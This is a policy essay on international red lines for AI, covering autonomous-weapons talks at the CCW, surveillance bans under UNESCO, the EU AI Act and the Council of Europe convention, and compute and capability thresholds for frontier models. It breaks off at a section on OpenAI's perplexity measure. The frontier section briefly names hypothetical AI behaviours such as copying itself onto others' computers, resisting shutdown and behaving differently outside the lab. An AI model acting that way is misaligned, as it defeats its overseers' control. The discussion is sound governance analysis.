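In September 2026 the CCW's expert group described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group left out cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. A drone that a soldier launches at one chosen tank therefore doesn't count as autonomous, however advanced its guidance, but the same drone does count if the soldier sends it to search a valley for tanks.

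Most of this definition describes a capability, but a ban on the capability alone would outlaw weapons that navies already rely on. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would often be too slow. Autonomy also depends largely on software, so an army could install an update that lets a drone fire without the human approval it once required.

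Some campaigners therefore focus on a narrower category, autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on these could cover manufacture and possession, as the Ottawa Convention does for anti-personnel mines, but it would raise a similar problem of definition. A drone that targets lorries will usually kill the driver, and negotiators would have to decide whether that makes it an anti-personnel weapon. The landmine negotiators had a comparable argument over mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person.

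States could also regulate how soldiers use the weapons without restricting the weapons themselves. The draft the experts discussed in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long has more control than one who only presses a launch button, but the phrase doesn't specify how much control is enough.

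Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records an argument between the United States and Austria about the concept of human control. The United States wanted to keep to existing humanitarian law because it thought a looser concept would mean different things in different countries. Austria replied that human control was not "too far away" from existing law, which already requires armies to do what they can to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. It also argued that a new technology justified a new concept.

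### The two-tier proposal

Many treaty proposals combine these approaches in two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons completely and regulating the use of the rest. In a working paper for the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting systems "designed or used to target humans directly". "Designed" covers a class of weapon, and "used" covers a way of using other weapons. Armies could use the remaining systems only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bridge or a house can also become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but under this proposal a person would have to make that judgement.

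The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, as Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains. This technical standard would require a minimum of reliability rather than cap a weapon's power, much like the 1996 rule on how many scattered mines may fail to destroy themselves. It would be harder to test than the mine rule, because the surroundings that confuse a drone's software may differ in every battle.

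Governments that oppose new law can also accept two tiers, depending on which weapons the ban covers. A Reuters report in bdnews24 (2026) describes talks on banning autonomous weapons that do not comply with existing humanitarian law and regulating others. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others that also base their prohibitions on that law. Armies already may not use unlawful weapons, so such a ban would mostly restate their duties. A ban on targeting people would go much further, because soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers.

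### From informal meetings to a text

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such meetings continued until 2016, when a review conference set up a formal expert group. In 2021 the members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch representative called this wording "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document.

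Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gathered the proposals into a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 supporters two months later, including France, Germany and Pakistan. Finland was on the list too, although it had given notice in July that it was leaving the landmine ban. By September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty.

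The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Under its recommendations, armies would keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They would also be able to stop the weapons where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. These are all conditions on use, and the report sets no numerical limit for any of them.

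The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It added that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, blames American and Russian delegates for deleting or weakening widely supported provisions. His newsletter favours a treaty, but the two governments' own proposals also show that they wanted much less than most other governments did.

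### The General Assembly vote

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A year earlier, 156 countries had supported a weaker text that asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

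The committee did not specify that the instrument should be legally binding, which probably helped win so many votes. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. At the review conference, the coalition recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

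The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority would be 86. Under the Vienna Convention's ordinary voting rule, the 98 states could have adopted a treaty over American and Russian objections if all of them were CCW members willing to vote for one. But a government that is "open to" negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty, so 98 is best taken as an upper estimate of the votes available that week.

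### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Their proposal left specific prohibitions to be settled in the negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested allowing two years.

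The United States proposed a non-binding document instead. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covered the weapons.

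| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Conference decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one. They had met similar obstruction at earlier meetings, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggests that those procedural disputes had made it hard to find anyone willing to chair the conference.

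*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", then the presumption that the result would become a protocol. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the other phrase.

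The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument "by consensus". It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and must report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

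The Swiss have a point, since the experts' previous task was only to list elements, and the United States did not get its five years or a guarantee that the document would be non-binding. But a single government can still block the experts from adopting a text, or block the parties from making an adopted text a protocol.

This failure counts against the simple form of the hypothesis. The offer at two in the morning did not commit anyone to a treaty, a ban on a class of weapon or a limit on autonomy. States could have satisfied it with a few restrictions on use, but Russia still refused. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia may have feared that a ban on targeting people would grow into a ban on owning the weapons. Even so, calling the proposal a use ban would not have won Russia over.

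### Why lasers and landmines are poor models

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer already doubted in 2021 that the campaign's strategy would work. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, they compare it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions (bombs that scatter smaller bombs), and argue that campaigners copied those successes although the problem was different. A landmine is an object that the public can easily picture and negotiators can define in a treaty, whereas autonomy is a function that armies can add to many kinds of weapon. Armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers, so they would give up more by accepting a ban.

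Rosert and Sauer also think campaigners should rely less on the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against landmines because a mine can never make the distinction, but engineers may improve software until it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The American paper of November 2026 makes a similar claim about protecting civilians. Rosert and Sauer prefer the argument that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also want states to require human control instead of trying to define a forbidden class of weapon.

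Their advice makes the rule easier to write, but perhaps not easier to accept. Austria and the United States disagreed about human control, and the phrase has not resolved their dispute. Supporters of the dignity argument also have to explain why it is worse for a soldier to be killed by a drone that chose its own target than by an artillery shell fired blindly into a wood. They can answer that a person at least decided to fire at that wood, but this point is harder to convey than the harm shown in a photograph of a child injured by a mine.

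Campaigners now have reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which could strengthen their case. Proving a breach of a future treaty would still be difficult. A photograph of a landmine can be enough to show that a landmine ban was broken, but a photograph of a wrecked drone does not show whether a person chose its target. Investigators would probably need the drone's software or records, which the army that launched it would have strong reasons to withhold.

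### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states wanting rules on these weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". The obvious model is the Ottawa process on landmines. Supporters of this route can answer Rosert and Sauer's doubts by noting that a treaty may influence governments that never join, as the landmine ban seems to have influenced the United States. Negotiators working without Russia could also agree on a definition and a ban, which the CCW has failed to do.

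Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a way to begin negotiations within the CCW. Under Article 8, the UN secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to every state if at least 65 parties to the convention agree. But the same article requires the conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority might therefore be able to start negotiations, but one government could still prevent the adoption of a protocol.

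Japan has argued for keeping the countries with advanced technology in the talks. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and that all the states concerned needed to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan but not its neighbours. The withdrawals from the landmine ban show that this worry can lead governments to leave a treaty they have already joined. The worry would probably be greater under a ban on autonomous weapons, because members would find it harder to tell whether anyone was cheating.

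The ICRC argues that delay also carries risks, because the dangers will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed the weapons widely. On 3 December it returned to its narrower goal in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

While delegates in Geneva were still arguing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The presidents had met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific countries. Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No text of the agreement has come to light, nor has any way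 to check whether either country keeps it.

As Bessent described it, this is a loose rule about use. It would leave both countries free to build any autonomous weapon, and "involved" could mean only that a person approves the area a drone will search. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States may have promised little new. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment, which both governments published, to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

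## Bans on surveillance uses of AI

Nearly every government in the world has endorsed a statement that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, although some use it that way. The statement is part of a voluntary text that the 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organization, adopted in 2021. The European Union adopted binding bans in 2024, but they include exceptions for the police and do not cover national security. All these rules restrict how AI is used, and none limits how accurate face-matching software may become or how many faces it may compare in a second.

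### UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The rule is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on proportionality. Social scoring usually means rating people by their behaviour and treating them accordingly, but the Recommendation defines neither that term nor mass surveillance. It also gives no single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology.

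The lack of definitions matters in practice. British police, for example, use cameras that compare each passerby's face with a list of wanted people. Civil liberties groups call this mass surveillance because the software scans thousands of people whom nobody suspects. The police reply that they are looking only for people on the list and delete the other faces immediately. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Recommendation gives no way to choose between them.

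Governments with much harsher systems could accept the sentence too. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used to collect information on the region's Muslims, and found that the system flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity. Two years later China adopted the Recommendation without having to admit that the sentence applied to anything it did. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" but did not name the states concerned. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, who presented the rule to the press, called such technologies "invasive", also without naming a country.

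The surveillance sentence seems to have caused little trouble in the negotiations. Delegates spent more than 40 hours between the two formal sessions on the part of the draft that contained it. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records arguments about gender, sanctions and whether AI systems could ever have legal personality, but none about surveillance. Russia and Iran tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Russia also objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. It persuaded the others to add that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", although several thought this was already clear. Russia was apparently more worried about having its conduct checked than about the rule on surveillance.

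UNESCO has no inspectors for AI and cannot impose penalties. It offers to assess how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation, but only if the country is interested. Still, the sentence on mass surveillance gave campaigners something to cite. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch welcomed that language and complained that the EU's draft AI law had nothing like it.

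### The surveillance bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the bans in Article 5 began to apply on 2 February 2025. Five of the banned practices are forms of surveillance.

| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | What it leaves lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping of facial images | Building face databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection |
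| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
| Social scoring | Scores based on behaviour or personality that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Proportionate scores used in their own context |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Help for a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
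| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places | Three exceptions, with a court's or independent authority's permission |

The rule on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. A city would probably break it by refusing someone a flat because software rated her social media posts as antisocial. A bank could still judge her loan application by how she had repaid earlier loans, because the information and the decision both concern credit.

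The rule on crime prediction bans assessments of a person's risk of offending that are based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. For example, police may not use software to predict that a man will commit burglary from his age, address and temperament alone. But if they already have his fingerprint from a burgled house, software may help them assess whether he was involved. The ban also generally doesn't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries rather than which people will commit them.

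In four of these five cases, the Act bans selling a system for the forbidden purpose as well as using it, just as the laser protocol bans both transfer and use. For live facial recognition, the ban covers only use. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the Act does not stop companies from putting such systems on the market. European police can therefore still buy the technology.

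### How exceptions settled the fight over live facial recognition

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained four kinds of ban, including limited ones on social scoring and live facial recognition, and the final law contains more. The legal study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) partly credits EU data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with protecting fundamental rights.

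In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban, without exceptions, on live facial recognition in public places. The member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, wanted their police to be able to use it for serious crimes. In the final round of talks, from 6 to 8 December 2023, the two sides agreed to prohibit the practice but to allow exceptions for police dealing with serious crimes.

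Parliament also won bans on scraping images of faces, on inferring emotions at work and in schools, and on some kinds of crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The governments kept several exemptions for the police, including one that let them start testing high-risk systems in real conditions without prior approval. In return, the governments agreed that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk police systems.

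The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the governments' representatives, recommended the deal partly by stressing how little it banned. It called the rule on biometric categorisation "very limited" and the one on crime prediction "limited and targeted". Because the Council can pass such laws by a qualified majority, no single government could have blocked this one. The bans are still narrow, so the consensus rule cannot be the only reason governments agree to weak restrictions on themselves.

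### What the police must show

The Act lets each member state decide whether to allow police to use live face matching, and for which purposes and crimes. In a country that has not passed a law permitting it, police cannot use it at all, even to look for a man suspected of armed robbery at a railway station.

The police must then show that they have one of the three purposes the Act accepts. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also look for people suspected of certain serious crimes, if the country's maximum sentence for the crime is at least four years in prison. The list of crimes includes armed robbery but not pickpocketing. Even for a listed crime, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for,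 not to scan the crowd for anyone who might be of interest.

Before switching the system on, the force must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. If 100,000 people pass through the station each day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, the search for one man will flag ten innocent passengers a day.

The police must also get permission from a court or an independent authority. They have to offer objective evidence or clear indications that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and limit it to a particular period, place and set of people. In an emergency they may start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused they must stop and delete the results. Officers may not arrest someone solely because the software reports a match. The police must notify two national regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the Commission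 every year, leaving out sensitive operational details.

Police can avoid the restrictions on live facial recognition by recording people and running the same software on the footage later, which the Act classifies as "high-risk" rather than forbidden. They may ask for permission up to 48 hours after the search, which needs only a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. This looser rule applies because of the delay, even though the cameras, the software and the ability to pick one face out of a crowd may be identical.

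### The exclusion of national security

None of these conditions applies to an intelligence service that watches the same station for spies, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The governments had a legal argument for this exclusion, since the EU's treaties leave national security to each country.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the intelligence service lent its system to detectives investigating a robbery, the Act would apply. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still protect the passengers. But the government initially decides what counts as national security, and passengers who do not know that a camera has scanned them are unlikely to challenge that decision.

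Denmark and Ireland have further exemptions because of older opt-outs from EU cooperation on justice. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act has two legal bases. The Act's restrictions on police use of biometrics and crime prediction rest on the EU's power over data protection, so they do not bind Denmark and only partly bind Ireland.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

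A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision and enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized", since each country appoints its own authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer a common interpretation, but national authorities and courts do not have to follow it.

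Fines are a weak deterrent for the police, because a police force has no commercial turnover and the Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

In March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. Attending was a petty offence, far below the Act's four-year threshold. Digital rights groups argued that Hungary was breaking Article 5, but that depended partly on whether the police matched faces live or afterwards, which outsiders could not easily establish.

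Laws can also be hard to enforce against foreign companies. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used an older privacy law to fine Clearview AI 30.5 million euros. The American company had scraped billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the surveillance bans unchanged. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include software for matching faces in recorded video, and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans applied from 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

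The new bans show that legislators can separate use from capability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. But a company may not sell a system that can foreseeably make the forbidden images unless the system has adequate safeguards.

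### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organization behind the Oviedo Convention, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Eleven non-member countries took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the eleven came from Africa, South or South-East Asia or mainland East Asia. China therefore took no part in the negotiations, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022.

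The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to seek a remedy when an AI system has violated their rights. The convention does not ban any use of AI. Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. A government that considers its own surveillance compatible with those rights can meet this duty without changing anything. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a campaigners' article on the OECD's website, overstates Article 16 by crediting the convention with "a moratorium" on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

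The convention also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law. It does not cover national defence. Parties may apply the obligations directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. Norway chose to apply them directly, while the EU declared that it would rely on the AI Act.

In 2026 the European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By late October, 20 countries had also signed, but none had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications,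 including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three Council of Europe members. Because of a three-month waiting period, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

### How broad the agreement is

The British campaign group Global Partners Digital published *Drawing the Line* (2026) just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The paper claims "broad agreement" among governments, technologists, civil society and faith leaders on several red lines, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. It argues that such bans need no new principle, because human rights law already restricts practices that a state cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

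Some evidence supports this view. UNESCO's members adopted a sentence against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, the EU passed its bans, and a bill before Brazil's legislature would outlaw social scoring. Hardly any government defends mass surveillance or social scoring under those names. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions concerned uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

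But human rights law also supports the exceptions. A test of necessity and proportionality permits any surveillance that a government can justify, and the EU's procedure for live facial recognition requires the police to provide that justification. Global Partners Digital wants red lines for harms that no safeguard could make acceptable, but European governments thought a judge's permission was enough of a safeguard for live face matching. Governments and campaigners can both condemn "biometric mass surveillance" while disagreeing about whether the term covers a camera at a station.

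Governments have also kept using and selling the technology. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and American companies supplied 32. Many of the users were democracies, and not all of these systems would count as mass surveillance, but the figures suggest that many governments would lose something under a strict ban.

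The AI Act does little about exports, because its bans on sales apply to the EU's own market. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had won a 2015 contract to supply facial recognition equipment to the police in Shanghai. A separate EU law of 2021 lets governments require export licences for products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. This is a supply control, but it may not cover software for visible cameras.

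### Why governments are hard to hold to these bans

In most weapons agreements, a government gives up a weapon in exchange for its enemies giving it up too, which makes its own soldiers safer. A ban on surveillance offers much less in return, because it mainly protects each government's own residents. Chile gains little if Belgium stops scanning faces in its stations, and if Belgium resumed, Chile could hardly retaliate by scanning its own residents.

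A government that agrees to the ban also runs the police whom the ban restrains. In the EU, each national government decides whether to permit live biometric matching, appoints the regulators and chooses whether to fine its own police. Such rules can still be useful. Governments have accepted other human rights treaties with the same weakness, such as the Convention against Torture, and independent courts sometimes enforce them.

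In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russian police had used facial recognition to identify and find Nikolay Glukhin, and that this had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him in the metro a few days later. He had no direct proof that they had used the technology, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, so the judges inferred it from the circumstances. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling.

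Foreign governments would find breaches even harder to detect. Satellites can photograph a missile base, but a camera used to match faces looks the same as one that only records, because the matching happens on a server. An operator can switch the matching off before an inspector arrives. Under a rule like the EU's, the inspector would also have to know whose face the police were looking for, and why. That would mean reading watchlists and case files, which governments guard closely and which contain private information about the people a ban is meant to protect.

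A ban on possession would be easier to check than a ban on use, as with landmines and missiles. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from obtaining, keeping or using facial recognition technology, but it had to amend the rule within months because it had accidentally outlawed its employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognizing their owner's face.

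## Capability red lines for frontier AI

Many proposals for frontier AI would limit what developers may build, whereas rules on surveillance limit what governments and companies may do with AI. The European Union, California and South Korea have already set size thresholds for AI models in law, but a developer that exceeds them only takes on extra duties, such as testing and reporting. Some researchers and campaigners, and lately some of the leading companies, want limits that would make developers stop, at least for a time. So far these limits exist only as proposals and as companies' promises about their own models.

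### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to prohibit "AI uses or behaviors deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". A use is something a person does with a system, such as letting it decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A behaviour is something the system does itself, perhaps unprompted, such as copying itself onto another company's computers or resisting shutdown. A model that can copy itself but never does would comply with a rule on behaviour but break a rule on capability.

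These differences affect when a regulator can act. It can test for a capability before a company releases a model, but it can punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it. Testers can try to provoke a model into forbidden behaviour in a laboratory, but one that behaves well there may behave differently elsewhere.

Laws also bind people and companies, not software, so a ban on a behaviour becomes a duty for whoever builds or runs the system. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, therefore did not sort prohibitions into uses and behaviours, since nearly all the prohibitions would have counted as uses.

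### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

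That model would be above the European Union's line and below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents, though it may argue that the model does not carry that risk. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets the line at 10²⁶ and requires large developers above it to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. South Korea also uses 10²⁶, but only for models that are also state of the art and meet a severity test. Like the reporting thresholds for chemical plants, these numbers determine who must answer to a regulator and do not limit how large a model may be.

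*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap training compute at 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring above 10²². Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task.

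### Why a fixed compute line ages

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models each year. A cap on uranium enrichment does not have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

The faster software improves, the sooner a red line based on compute becomes outdated. By one estimate, reported by Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine months. The cost of using AI has fallen much faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold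 drop.

The table applies both rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Years from now | Compute for the same ability, halving every nine months | Compute for the same ability, falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the slower rate, a developer could match today's model in three years while staying under the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, it could do so in two years while staying below even the level the draft treaty would ban. The last column probably overstates the decline, because Epoch's estimate is of the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper. Still, the compute needed falls in both columns.

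The 10²⁶ line may already be out of date. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier. Some of the most capable models in the world may not be "frontier models" under California's definition, depending on how regulators count later rounds of training.

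Lawmakers could keep lowering the line, but each reduction would catch more ordinary models. The draft treaty's ban would already have stopped the training of two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a low figure because they think a line set too high would do much more damage than one set too low.

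### Tests for dangerous abilities

Regulators could test directly for the abilities they fear instead of using a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of some of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves their rate of success. Several developers have named such abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They consider the risk from a model with such an ability intolerable unless it has adequate safeguards.

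The results can be hard to interpret. Suppose that 2 out of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 out of 20 succeed with it. The model appears to triple the success rate, but even if it made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in almost a quarter of such trials. A larger trial would show whether the model helps, but how large an improvement should stop a model's release is a policy decision. The test also measures only what those novices managed with the tools they had, and someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

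Most governments that require tests have not decided what counts as failing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and most of those that name a test do not state a threshold or a condition for failure. Only two mention tests of how much a model adds to what people could already do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in methods for assessing risk. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use the "state of the art", but experts disagree about what that is. General-purpose models can fail in ways that nobody has thought to list, unlike nuclear reactors, for which engineers can list most of the ways they might fail.

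Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on the companies' goodwill. They test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and evaluators report that they often get only days to do it. Inspectors of chemical plants, by contrast, have a treaty right to enter.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, based on how well a model predicts text. He argued that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

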